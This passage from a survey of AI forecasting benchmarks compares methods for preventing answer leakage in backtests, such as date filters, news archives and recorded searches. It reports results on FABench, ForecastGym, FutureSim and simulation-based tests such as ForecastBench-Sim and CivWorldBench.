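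FutureSearch checked whether Claude Opus 5 already knew any of the outcomes, because the model's cutoff is very close to the forecast dates. The model failed to name the winners of five events from May 2026, including the Eurovision Song Contest. If it had learned the answers, its lead over other models should have been larger on questions that resolved soon after its cutoff, but it was not. It also did not make unusually many near-certain forecasts. Five events are a small sample, but together the checks make extensive leakage unlikely. FutureSearch concedes that knowing more about the news of spring 2026 may still have helped the model search.

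The results for FutureSearch's own system call for more caution, since the company sells access to the system and develops it on the same benchmark. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page omits the system because it combines several runs. FutureSearch accepts that a team can overfit a benchmark it uses for development, and uses live tournaments as a check. Its bot came a close second in Metaculus' summer 2026 bot tournament, so at least some of the improvement carries over to new questions.

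A full run of an earlier BTF-3 set of 1,907 questions cost about $2,000 and took hours, whereas a live tournament takes months. But FutureSearch has to collect most of the web pages while the questions are open, so it can't easily build a new set for a date that has already passed.

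## FABench and ForecastGym: controlling what a search returns

Storing web pages for each question works only if the testers choose the questions in advance. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 control an agent's evidence differently. FABench combines a large news archive, not built around particular questions, with live search results that a language model screens for later information. ForecastGym records what commercial search services return while questions are open, then replays it once the outcomes are known. The best agents on FABench forecast about as well as market prices, but every model on ForecastGym did worse than the market.

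### What gets past a date filter

DuckDuckGo's date filter is even less reliable than Google's. For 55% of questions, El Lahib and colleagues found at least one page on DuckDuckGo that gave away the answer, compared with 41% on Google.

They also measured how much such pages help a forecaster, using 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned the answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 when it read only pages without later information, and 0.108 when it read the pages with the strongest leaks. The model had also sorted the pages, so it may have made the same mistakes in both roles, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

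Some leaks contain no statement that a filter could catch. For a 2021 question on whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025. The timeline mentioned no war, so a reader could infer that the answer was no.

Researchers therefore add more checks. Murphy combined the Brave search engine's date filter with date limits on data tools, a block on the websites used to settle questions, and a language model that looks for leaks. *FutureSim* (2026) found that Brave's filter let through updated articles and rankings influenced by later events.

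Even careful filtering misses some leaks. *OracleProto* (2026) audited 10,000 search results that had passed its filter and found that 1.37% still reported events from after the cutoff. Bridgewater estimated a similar rate for its own system. An agent may see dozens of results per question. If each result independently had a 1.37% chance of leaking, an agent that saw 50 would have about a 50% chance of seeing at least one leak. But many leaks are irrelevant to the question, which may be why removing the ones Bridgewater flagged hardly changed its score.

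### Agentic Time Machine

*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lets agents search today's web, but a language model first filters every search result and page. This model is given the question, the cutoff date and the correct answer, and it removes anything that reveals the answer or is dated after the cutoff.

Five models scored between 48 and 69 out of 100 on 61 resolved FutureX questions without the filter, and between 23 and 35 with it. When asked for the highest price Apple's shares would reach on 23 January 2026, GPT-5.4 gave the exact figure, $249.41, in all three unfiltered runs. With the filter on, it answered between $250.90 and $252.40.

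Part of the drop may come from losing legitimate evidence. In a check of 150 page visits, the filter caught all 41 pages with leaks but also blocked 14 of the 109 the agent should have been allowed to read. One of the 14 was a *Variety* article, published two days before the Oscar nominations, that predicted *Bugonia* would be nominated for Best Picture. The prediction was correct, so the filter treated it as a leak.

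A filter that is given the answer can also bias the evidence. Suppose seven articles predict that a film will be nominated and three predict that it won't. If the film is nominated, the filter might remove four of the seven correct predictions, leaving three on each side. If it isn't, the filter might remove two of the three correct predictions, leaving seven wrong predictions and one correct one. In both cases, the remaining articles favour the wrong answer more than the full set did.

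Chai and colleagues accept some overblocking because a missed leak invalidates the test, while an agent can usually find a substitute for a blocked article. They report a correlation of 0.92 between scores with the filter and scores from a week of live FutureX questions. This result is encouraging but less precise than it looks, because the 11 data points are repeated runs of only five methods.

### How FABench chooses questions and screens pages

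Wang and colleagues built FABench so they could make a new set of questions for any past date their news archive covers. Language-model agents wrote 254 of the 287 questions, and the other 33 came from Polymarket.

Many questions are about scheduled releases, such as company earnings, central-bank decisions and official statistics. The agents took these from calendars published before the forecast date of 1 July 2026. A fixed rule sets each threshold using earlier figures, so the outcome can't influence it. For a company's earnings, the threshold is normally the midpoint of the company's own forecast range. Other questions are about one-off events found in news, event calendars and prediction markets, such as whether OpenAI would release GPT-6 by the end of September.

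The first release did not fully follow this design. In five subject areas, including geopolitics, sports and health, the agents wrote questions while searching the open web, where some outcomes were already visible. Experts also chose the final Polymarket questions. Hindsight could therefore have affected which questions were included, although nothing suggests that it favoured the models.

The archive holds 20.1 million English news pages that Common Crawl captured between September 2025 and the forecast date, and 684 Wikipedia articles as they stood just before that date. The search program ranks pages with BM25, the word-matching formula used in Autocast, and takes its word statistics only from these texts. Later events therefore can't affect the pages or their order, unlike in Bench to the Future, where a live Google search sets the order.

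A news archive lacks many company, regulator and trade pages, so agents can also search the live web. The program asks for results from before 1 July, downloads the current version of each page and passes it to a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for review. The model is given the forecast date but neither the question nor the answer. It removes sidebars and other additions, then judges whether the remaining text could have been public by that date. A prediction like the one in *Variety* would pass this check.

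The agent never receives a page that contains later information or whose timing stays unclear. Chai and colleagues let undated pages through, and in one case an agent copied a closing value for the Nikkei share index from an undated LinkedIn post about a different day.

The reviewer withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. Wang and colleagues had it check 3,087 pages a second time with more reasoning, and it made the same decision on 95.7% of them. Only 14 pages passed the first review but failed the second for revealing later information. This shows the reviewer is consistent, but the comparison can't detect leaks it missed both times.

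### What retrieval adds

Each model forecast every question in four settings: without retrieval, with the archive, with screened web search, and with both. It could make up to 100 searches and page reads per question. The table gives Brier Index scores (higher is better). The last column is the average number of pages a model opened per question when it had both sources.

| Model | No retrieval | Archive | Screened web | Both | Pages opened |
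|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 | 6.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 56.2 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 54.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 0.6 |

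Retrieval helped every model in every setting, and access to both sources raised the score by 3.4 points on average. The archive alone provided about four fifths of that gain. Since its pages predate the forecast date, leaked answers can't explain most of the improvement.

Having both sources was no better than having one. When scores differed between the three retrieval settings, the forecast made with both sources was the best 32% of the time and the worst 32%. Another run with the same information would do about as well, so the agents don't seem to have picked out the better source.

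Models that opened more pages gained more from retrieval, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends more on how much a model researches than on what it already knows. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across only eight models, and the correlation calculated from their figures for the archive-only runs is only about 0.56. In those runs, GPT-6 Astra opened a page on fewer than half of the questions and still gained 3.2 points, because search results include the beginning of each article. Limiting the same model to different numbers of pages would be a better test.

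An earlier run also makes the benefit look less certain. On 232 questions posed as of 1 March, with at most 20 searches and page reads each, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 54.1 without retrieval, 52.6 with the archive and 53.6 with screened web search.

Other studies also found that search usually helps but sometimes does harm. Alur and colleagues report that their system had a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it in Bridgewater's small live test. Lee and colleagues found that search improved all ten of their models overall but made seven worse on politics. On FABench, geopolitics was the only subject where the average score fell with both sources. Wang and colleagues suggest that news on such questions is largely commentary and conflicting predictions.

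### The questions agents got wrong

On 76 of the 287 questions, the models' average Brier score was above 0.25 both without retrieval and with retrieval from the two sources. Retrieval lowered the score to below 0.25 on another 41 questions and raised it above 0.25 on 11.

A score above 0.25 on one question means only that the forecast was on the wrong side of 50%, which can happen even when the model reasoned well. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always gave the more likely outcome a 75% chance would be on the wrong side a quarter of the time, and 76 of 287 is 26%. The count therefore doesn't measure how many of the misses were avoidable.

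The agents' research records are more informative, although Wang and colleagues traced only eight questions. Retrieval helped in one case, when the Bank of Korea raised its interest rate in July. Without retrieval, models gave a 60% to 83% chance that the bank would leave the rate unchanged. With retrieval, they found a split vote at the previous meeting and rising inflation, and none put that chance above 30%.

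The traced failures had three causes:

- **Preferring an unofficial report.** With web search alone, four models gave at least a 50% chance that India would launch an uncrewed test of its Gaganyaan spacecraft by mid-September. At least two relied on a launch window reported on social media, although the head of the programme had more recently said that the launch would be at the end of the year or later. It did not take place by the deadline.
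- **Following a mistaken consensus.** Models gave a 72% to 99% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. It earned $43.1 million, less than any published forecast.
- **Applying a fact to the wrong case.** Models read that a gold coin showing Donald Trump would take months to produce, and assumed the same of every Trump coin. They missed a $1 coin that the US Mint released much faster.

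The *Moana* forecasts may have been reasonable, since every published forecast was too high. The other two cases are clearer mistakes because the agents could have avoided them with information available at the time.

### How ForecastGym records and replays a search

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) collected news while their questions were still open, so they didn't have to reconstruct later what had been public. On 14 September 2026, they selected 150 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi and Polymarket that were due to close within two weeks. Every two days, a program searched for news on each open question and saved the results. Every saved document was therefore public when the program found it, regardless of the date on the page. Page dates would have been a poor way to check this, since only 37% of the documents had one.

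The program used four commercial search services. Serper returns Google's results, Exa searches its own index by meaning, and Tavily and Parallel return page text or excerpts selected for language models. For each question, a language model wrote up to four queries, and the program sent each one to all four services. The queries covered the rule and source for settling the question, the latest news, how often similar events happen, and reasons the likely outcome might not occur. If a service's results lacked needed information, the model could send that service up to two more queries.

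After the outcomes were known, Tao and colleagues replayed the recordings to forecasting models in date order. They removed results that showed the question's market price, so that models couldn't copy it. The forecast at time t is

pₜ = f(q, Eₜ, Mₜ₋₁)

where f is the model, q the question, Eₜ the results from one search service and Mₜ₋₁ what the model remembers from earlier forecasts. Because the recordings don't change, a tester can vary the model, the search service or the memory and keep the other two fixed.

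To check whether an ordinary backtest would have worked, they repeated some of the searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known. A language model judged whether the new results effectively stated the outcome. Gemini 3.8 Flash then forecast the questions from the date-filtered results. Parallel had no suitable date filter.

| Search results | Outcome revealed, no filter | Outcome revealed, date filter | Gemini's Brier score |
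|---|---|---|---|
| Exa, repeated | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Tavily, repeated | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Serper, repeated | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, recorded live | 10% | – | 0.224 |

Exa's filter left out pages with a later date but let through the many pages without a date. With its results, Gemini appeared to forecast extraordinarily well. The 10% for the live recordings comes mostly from the judge's false alarms and from outcomes that were already practically settled, such as a film's review score. The other percentages are therefore probably a little too high. About three quarters of the questions were about sports and culture, where final scores and reviews soon appear online, so the rates may be lower for other subjects.

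### Why the models did worse than the market

In the main comparison, every model used recorded search results from Tavily and kept short notes between forecasts. Five of the 150 questions were still unsettled and one was cancelled, which left 144. The first two columns give the Brier score for the last forecast on each question, and the third gives the gap to the market over all forecasts.

| Forecaster | Without search results | With search results | Gap to market |
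|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.266 | 0.208 | 0.018 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.260 | 0.217 | 0.022 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.300 | 0.218 | 0.028 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.258 | 0.220 | 0.028 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.279 | 0.244 | 0.046 |
| Market price | – | 0.176 | – |

All five gaps are statistically significant. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol after the questions had resolved, so Tao and colleagues left it out of the ranking. Its poor score without search results suggests that it had not learned the outcomes.

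Combining the models with the market did not help either. An average that gave the market 80% of the weight scored 0.179, slightly worse than the market alone. In the Berkeley study, the same weighting had slightly improved on the human crowd.

To find out why the models did worse, Gemini 3.8 Flash examined 111 cases in which they trailed the market by more than 0.1. For each case, it looked for a fact that would have improved the forecast and checked whether the models had received it. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models had not received as to information they had misread.

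For one album, every service returned first-week sales projections of at most 46,000 copies. The market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. Traders had presumably seen sales or streaming data that the searches did not return. Another error came from misreading. The models' search results showed that limits on the Panama Canal allowed at most 226 ships in a week, but three models still gave a 43% to 60% chance of more than 225, while the market gave 6%.

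The judge knew the outcomes and was one of the models under test, so the three-to-one ratio is only a rough guide. But a separate result also suggests that the models were missing information. The models' average forecast was as well calibrated as the market price but only about half as good at separating events that happened from those that didn't.

### Changing the search service or the memory

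With Gemini as the forecaster, the final Brier score was 0.212 with Parallel, 0.213 with Exa, 0.218 with Tavily and 0.255 with Serper. This range of 0.043 is larger than the range of 0.027 across the four ranked models.

Most of that range comes from Serper. The other three services differ by only 0.006, and the models other than Claude Sonnet 5 differ by only 0.003. The result shows that a poor search service can harm forecasts more than a weaker model, but it doesn't show that the choice of service always matters more than the choice of model. Serper may also have been at a disadvantage because the models could not open the pages it listed. FABench's agents also used Serper, but they could read each page that passed the review.

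The effect was smaller in other tests. On ForecastBench, Alur and colleagues found a difference of only 0.004 between two unnamed search services, whether or not the agents chose their own queries. Many ForecastBench questions rely little on news, so the choice of service may matter less there. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) tested one GPT-5.4 agent on 100 difficult factual questions. The agent's accuracy was similar across search services, even though they returned different evidence.

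Memory made forecasts steadier but only slightly more accurate. Averaged over all forecasts, Gemini scored 0.228 with notes and 0.237 without memory. Without memory, it changed its probability by an average of 8.4 percentage points between forecasts, and only half of the changes were in the same direction as the market's. With notes, the average change was 4.5 points, and 59% of the changes were in the market's direction. Rereading all the earlier results took twice as much input as keeping notes and was no more accurate.

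Notes can also preserve a mistake. Before Norway's central bank raised its interest rate in September, all four ranked models repeatedly recorded signs of weaker inflation in their notes and lowered their forecasts, while the market's forecast rose. These tests lasted at most two weeks, and memory may matter more over the three months of FutureSim.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree about the market

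FABench compares models with the market on 54 questions. Of these, 33 come from Polymarket and the other 21 match a Polymarket contract, although 19 of those contracts have slightly different rules. With both sources, six of the eight models scored between 1.8 Brier Index points below the market and 2.7 above it, and the best three scored above it. Without retrieval, every model scored below the market. Wang and colleagues describe the leading agents as roughly level with the market.

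| | FABench | ForecastGym |
|---|---|---|
| Questions compared with the market | 54 | 144 |
| Time until the deadline | 2 to 184 days, median 62 (all 287 questions) | up to 14 days |
| Searches | chosen by the agent | fixed in advance |
| Evidence | search results and whole pages | search results only |
| Forecasts per question | 1 | up to 7 |

Part of the disagreement may be chance. When Wang and colleagues compared the archive with web search on 233 questions, the leading models' 95% confidence intervals were between ±1.2 and ±1.9 points. With only 54 questions, they would be about twice as wide. The interval for the gap between a model and the market is probably wider still, because two runs of one model tend to share more mistakes than a model and the market do. A typical gap in ForecastGym is 0.028, or about three points, so FABench can't rule out a gap of that size for a model that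 appears level with the market.

Weaker models are unlikely to be the main reason for ForecastGym's result. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was among the leaders on FABench but did significantly worse than the market on ForecastGym. GPT-6.1 Sol, which is newer than any of the OpenAI models on FABench, also trailed the market on ForecastGym.

The choice of questions probably affects the results, but in mixed ways. Lee and colleagues found that models do best against the market long before a question closes, which would favour FABench's agents. They also found that models do better when the market is undecided, which would favour the models on ForecastGym, which included only questions priced between 10% and 90%.

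The question topics make the disagreement harder to explain. ForecastGym has many sports questions, but the models were within 0.004 of the market on ordinary bets about winners and scores, so nearly all the gap between the models and the market comes from other questions. Only three of FABench's 33 Polymarket questions are about sports.

FABench's markets may also have been easier to match. Half of its Polymarket questions had a total trading volume of about $10,000 or less, and a price based on so little trading can miss public information. Tao and colleagues included busy and quiet markets in nearly equal numbers but don't give their trading volumes, so we can't tell whether FABench's markets were more thinly traded.

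Freedom to search may close the gap. An agent on FABench can follow up a clue and open a whole page, while a model on ForecastGym has to work with the saved results. This would fit the finding that missing information hurt the ForecastGym models more than misreading did. In Bridgewater's tests, however, letting agents choose their own searches improved the Brier score by only about 0.003, far less than ForecastGym's gap.

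Neither paper tests these explanations. A direct test would let agents search freely on ForecastGym's next set of questions while they are open, and give the same models the recorded results for comparison. The questions, dates and market prices would then be identical in both conditions.

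## FutureSim: agents that revise their forecasts as news arrives

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, May 2026) tests forecasting agents over three simulated months, whereas ForecastGym's questions stayed open for at most two weeks. FutureSim's agents read the news day by day, decide which forecasts to revise, and see the answers as questions resolve. Much of the team had also built OpenForesight.

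### How the simulation works

The simulation starts on 24 December 2025 with 330 open-ended questions, all visible from the first day. They resolve on 84 dates between 1 January and 28 March 2026. A program wrote the questions from Al Jazeera articles, using a stricter version of the OpenForesight method that kept about 3% of more than 10,000 articles. About half the questions are about international politics or war, and nearly a quarter are about sports.

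On the first day, an agent can search 7.1 million news articles going back to January 2023. Another 244,000 arrive over the following 88 days. The agent can also write code and keep notes. The environment has only two actions. One submits or revises a forecast, with up to five possible answers and a probability for each. The other moves the simulation to the next day, when the program adds new articles and, for any question that has resolved, reveals the answer and the agent's score. An agent can search as much as it likes before moving on.

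The articles come from CommonCrawl News, the archive that OpenForesight used. Goel and colleagues block the agent's internet access and hide articles published after the simulated date. The search tool ranks articles partly by meaning, using a language model that finished training in mid-2025, so later events can't affect the ranking. The team had also tried the search service Brave. When an agent looked up the women's Olympic downhill race on a simulated 30 January, Brave returned a page dated 9 January that listed the medallists from the 8 February race.

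The answer to a question may also be known before the simulation begins. One draft question was which country a regional health agency would review alongside the United States at a meeting on measles in April 2026. A model with web search judged that the answer, Mexico, had been clear since November 2025, so the team dropped the question. They moved the resolution date of each remaining question to the first day that public evidence settled the answer.

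FutureSim's questions still reflect some hindsight. Agents can see each question's resolution date, which may hint at when something will happen because the researchers set it after the events. The questions also share OpenForesight's bias towards things that happened. DeepSeek V4 Pro often put probability on answers such as "no new appointment", which may have been sensible in December but lowered its score.

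### A score for several answers

For each question, the score is

1 − Σ(p − outcome)²

The sum includes every answer the agent named. If the agent left out the correct answer, the sum also includes that answer, with p = 0. The outcome is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Suppose an agent gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.3.

| Correct answer | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
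| A | 1 − (0.4² + 0.3²) | 0.75 |
| B | 1 − (0.6² + 0.7²) | 0.15 |
| Neither | 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 1²) | −0.45 |

An agent scores 0 for giving no forecast, 1 for complete confidence in the right answer, and −1 for complete confidence in a wrong one. Goel and colleagues call this a Brier skill score, but unlike the skill score in TimeSeek, it doesn't compare the agent with a market.

FutureSim's scoring rule matches OpenForesight's when an agent names only one answer. OpenForesight gives no credit for a good second choice, but on FutureSim a forecaster who gives two candidates 35% and 30% can name both, and gains 0.39 if the second wins.

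If π is the true probability of each named answer, the expected score is

Σπ² − Σ(p − π)²

As under OpenForesight's rule, the second term means that forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The first term can't be negative, so a forecaster that knows little but reports its confidence honestly can still expect a score of at least zero. A clearly negative average over many questions is therefore a sign of overconfidence, not just ignorance.

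One question was who would be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister. The *FutureSim* project page shows one of the forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which gave Balendra Shah 34%, Khagendra Sunar 18%, Sushila Karki 12%, Kulman Ghising 8% and Gagan Thapa 5%, and left the remaining 23% unassigned. The question resolved to Shah on 6 March, so this forecast scores 0.51. It would have scored 0.19 if the answer had been Sunar, and −0.17 if the answer had been someone not on the list.

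GPT-5.5 revised these probabilities as news came in. Goel and colleagues found that its forecasts moved similarly to Polymarket prices, but slightly later. They think the delay arose because the news store was less up to date than traders' sources and contained no social media posts. They also thought GPT-5.5 cited reasonable evidence for its revisions.

The instructions tell agents to maximise their average score over all the days a question is open, so a good forecast raises the average more if it comes early. Suppose an agent held the forecast above for the first 50 of the question's 72 days, then gave Shah 90% and everyone else 0%. Its average score would be 0.66. The published results use a simpler measure, the score of the forecast an agent holds on a given day.

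### How the agents performed

Goel and colleagues ran five models three times each at their highest reasoning settings. GPT-5.5 was clearly the best. By the end, the answer it rated most likely was right on about 25% of the questions, and its average score was positive. Claude Opus 4.6 came second. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus had negative scores, so they would have done better by submitting nothing.

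The 25% is low partly because the team removed questions that models could answer confidently from old news. This filtering makes the figure hard to compare with accuracy on other benchmarks. On 229 of the 330 questions, none of the four best models ended with the right answer as its first choice, even with an improved scaffold.

When the top answer in GPT-5.5's final forecast was wrong, the model had given it a probability of at least 50% in 27.4% of cases and at least 75% in 9.1%. Goel and colleagues call this significant overconfidence, though a calibrated forecaster would also get some answers wrong at those probabilities. By a rough calculation, at least 45% of the answers GPT-5.5 gave 50% or more were wrong. If those forecasts averaged 65%, for example, a calibrated forecaster would have been wrong on 35%. This suggests overconfidence, but the weaker models' negative scores are clearer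 evidence of it.

Polymarket also had contracts on a few of the questions. GPT-5.5 was sometimes ahead of the market price, including on the winner of the Super Bowl, but it did much worse than the market on the Grammy awards and a British by-election. Goel and colleagues suggest that traders could make large profits where the model led, but with so few markets, some of those leads could easily be luck.

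The scaffold had a large effect. In the main comparison, each model ran in an existing coding tool, such as OpenAI's Codex for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code for Opus. In early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen forecast on the first day and then skipped ahead, so the team added instructions to keep updating. The team also built its own scaffold, which shows the agent how much working memory is left, gives it separate notes for each question, and makes it update them before moving to the next day. With this scaffold, the weaker models improved over the simulation and reached positive scores. The team had developed it on older OpenForesight questions rather than tuning it to the test.

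The same questions can't fairly test many newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, because their knowledge cutoffs are after the last question resolved. Goel and colleagues plan to keep updating the questions and articles, and their program can run with any dated collection of news.

### Why daily updating fell short

To find out what held agents back, the team changed one part of the test at a time and had GPT-5.5 forecast the same questions after each change.

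| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asked each question separately, the day before it resolved | 31.2% |
| Normal simulation with daily updating | 24.8% |
| Simulation with no new articles after the first day | 17.9% |

New articles clearly helped. Without them, GPT-5.5 kept revising its forecasts anyway, became more confident in them and ended with a negative score.

Goel and colleagues take the gap between 31.2% and 24.8% as evidence that the agent adapts inefficiently to news. But the agent had to manage hundreds of questions at once in the simulation, whereas it could work on one at a time when they were asked separately. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from sticking too closely to old forecasts and how much from neglecting questions. Asking the questions separately also didn't significantly improve the Brier skill score, so the agent named the right answer more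 often but distributed its probabilities poorly.

Searching freely on the day before resolution gave about twice the accuracy of a single search based on the question's title. Free searching had helped much less in Bridgewater's tests, but Bridgewater compared it with a fuller fixed procedure, which is much harder to beat than a single search.

In another experiment, every agent started from Qwen's poor first forecasts. GPT-5.5, Opus and DeepSeek improved on them by similar amounts, GLM improved less and Qwen hardly at all. None reached a score of zero by the end, although the program kept reporting their negative scores. Starting again would have worked better, since stronger models had reached positive scores from their own first forecasts. Goel and colleagues conclude that agents become anchored to bad forecasts.

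The instructions are another likely cause. The team told agents in its scaffold not to forecast a question again from scratch unless they found specific new evidence. This makes sense for an agent with good forecasts, but it discouraged these agents from replacing bad ones. A fairer test of anchoring would leave the instruction out.

The team also ran three copies of an older model, DeepSeek V3.2, side by side and showed each the average of their forecasts. Their forecasts moved towards the average, while those of copies run separately diverged. The team had told the copies that their grade depended on beating the others, which should reward useful disagreement. If agents on a real market behaved this way, adding more of them would contribute little new information.

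### Memory and the size of revisions

All three models tested without long-term notes did worse than with them. With notes, agents could reuse evidence and lessons from resolved questions, and they were less likely to overreact when a search returned weak or outdated articles. But they sometimes treated their own earlier reasoning as fact and became overconfident. Models on ForecastGym made a similar mistake before Norway's interest-rate decision.

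Notes can also help within a single forecast, where search results accumulate until they crowd out the useful evidence. Murphy's agent keeps a probability and a written summary of the evidence, and revises both at every step. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, also remove the raw search results. When their agent finishes a line of research, it records its current probabilities, the evidence, what it has searched for and what it still needs to find out. It then continues with only the question and these notes.

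On 126 Polymarket questions, this method improved the Brier score of a small Qwen model from 0.221 to 0.193. Training improved it further to 0.147, compared with 0.134 for the human forecasters. In the last stage of training, another language model graded the agent's searching and reasoning without access to the outcomes, to avoid rewarding lucky guesses. But in a separate check of 150 forecasts, those with reasoning errors were right about as often as those without. Chai and colleagues conclude that one can't detect bad reasoning from outcomes, but the result could also mean that the errors they looked for have little effect on accuracy.

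A good revision moves the forecast in the right direction and by the right amount. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) found that models often move in the right direction but too little, and occasionally move in the wrong direction. It judged the models' revisions against those of human forecasters, who can also misjudge news. With real events, nobody can calculate how much a piece of news should have changed the probability.

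### Conditional and causal questions

FutureSim can replay the same three months for every agent because the agents' forecasts don't affect events. It therefore can't test how a public forecast can change the outcome, as when a warning about a bank leads customers to withdraw their money. People making decisions also want to know what would happen under each option, but a replay contains only the events that followed the one chosen.

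A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. Alexander gives the example of whether a stock market crash becomes more likely if the Democrats win the next election. Several companies already offer such forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before Alexander's November 2026 article, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions.

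Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer the question that matters. Suppose the economy has a 50% chance of being weak before an election. The opposition has an 80% chance of winning if the economy is weak and a 40% chance if it is strong. Whoever wins, a weak economy has a 70% chance of still being weak a year later, and a strong one has a 30% chance of becoming weak.

| | Chance of a weak economy a year later |
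|---|---|
| If the opposition wins | 57% |
| If the government wins | 40% |
| If someone could choose the winner, either way | 50% |

The first two rows are correct conditional forecasts, but they don't mean that the opposition harms the economy, because it wins more often when the economy is already weak. The third row answers the causal question of what happens if only the winner changes.

Alexander reports a suggestion to get closer to a causal forecast by adding background conditions, such as the state of the economy before the vote. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human forecaster but manageable for an AI system. The method works only if the list includes everything that affects both the election and the later economy. At least one company tries something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works.

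### Replaying a simulated world

In a computer game, a tester can check the answers by loading a saved game, changing one thing and letting it run again. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, proposed this in 2017 for human forecasters, who would read reports on games of *Civilization* played by the computer.

Lee, Merrill and Karger applied the idea to language models in *ForecastBench-Sim* (June 2026). They used Freeciv, a free game modelled on *Civilization* in which rival states found cities, develop technologies, trade and fight. They stopped each game at turn 60 and gave models a written report on its history. One question was whether a state called Komi would have more than 25 cities at turn 240. For causal questions, they edited the saved game by adding 500 gold to a state's treasury or changing its government to a republic, then let the game continue.

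The June version scored each forecast against a single continuation of the game. A longer November paper, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), ran each saved game 1,000 times with different random events. If a state wins a war in 300 of the runs, the true probability q is about 30%. A forecast f then scores (f − q)², the avoidable part of the expected Brier score, so luck in a single outcome no longer affects the result.

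The researchers tested 24 models on three simulations: Freeciv, a version of the city-building game *SimCity*, and an epidemic. In Freeciv, each model forecast an event, then learned one fact about what happened later in the game and forecast again. The correct new probability is the event's frequency among the runs in which that fact is true. When the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so badly that, on average, their second forecasts were no better than their first.

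Most of the error was already in the first forecasts. After the update, the models' average error was 0.119. A forecaster who ignored the new fact but knew the event's original probability would have had an error of 0.015. A simple rule based on the event's frequency in other games had an error of 0.064, and no model beat it, though the models had not seen those games.

For the causal questions, models forecast infections during the epidemic in a population of 5,000, with and without a vaccination campaign on day 21 that reached 25%, 50% or 90% of people. All 23 models in this comparison did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. Without vaccination, only seven of 24 models beat standard epidemic equations that used just the information in the report, so better forecasts were possible with the information the models had.

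The models also underestimated the chance of high values. A quantity should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile about 25% of the time, but in Freeciv it did so 56% of the time when the models forecast 150 turns ahead. Lee and colleagues found the same error in forecasts of historical US measles cases, which exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time at 20 weeks. This suggests that some mistakes in simulations also occur with real data.

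Rankings on the simulations correlated at 0.90 with Metaculus' FutureEval and 0.86 with Prophet Arena, but only 0.37 with ForecastBench. More capable models tend to do well on every kind of test, which could produce these correlations without any special link to forecasting. After adjusting for general capability, Lee and colleagues got 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, and all three confidence intervals included zero.

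### CivWorldBench: changing one thing in a strategy game

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger test with 475 Freeciv worlds. Models make ordinary forecasts, infer hidden facts such as how aggressive a state is, and predict the effects of 11 kinds of change. For each change, the program continues a saved game in several versions: one with no change, one with the real change, and one with a trivial version of it as a placebo. The real change might raise a state's aggression setting by 90 points, and the placebo by 3.

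The predicted effect is the difference between a model's forecasts with and without the change. The actual effect is the difference between the two continuations of the game. The score for effect size is

1 − Σ|predicted effect − actual effect| / Σ|actual effect|

An exact prediction scores 1, and predicting no effect scores 0. If a change reduces a state's population by 10 units and the model predicts a reduction of 25, the score is −0.5, even though the direction is right. The table shows results for four of the 11 models, and for GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual on the game and extra tools.

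| Forecaster | Direction right | Effect-size score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65% | −0.08 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57% | −0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 61% | −0.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | −0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with manual and tools | 76% | +0.13 |

All 11 models scored below zero, so predicting no effect from the change would have been more accurate. They also changed their forecasts about as much for placebos as for real changes. Li and colleagues attribute this to overreaction. Ordinary variation may also contribute, because each predicted effect comes from two separate answers, and a model can answer the same question differently each time. Asking each question several times would help separate the two explanations.

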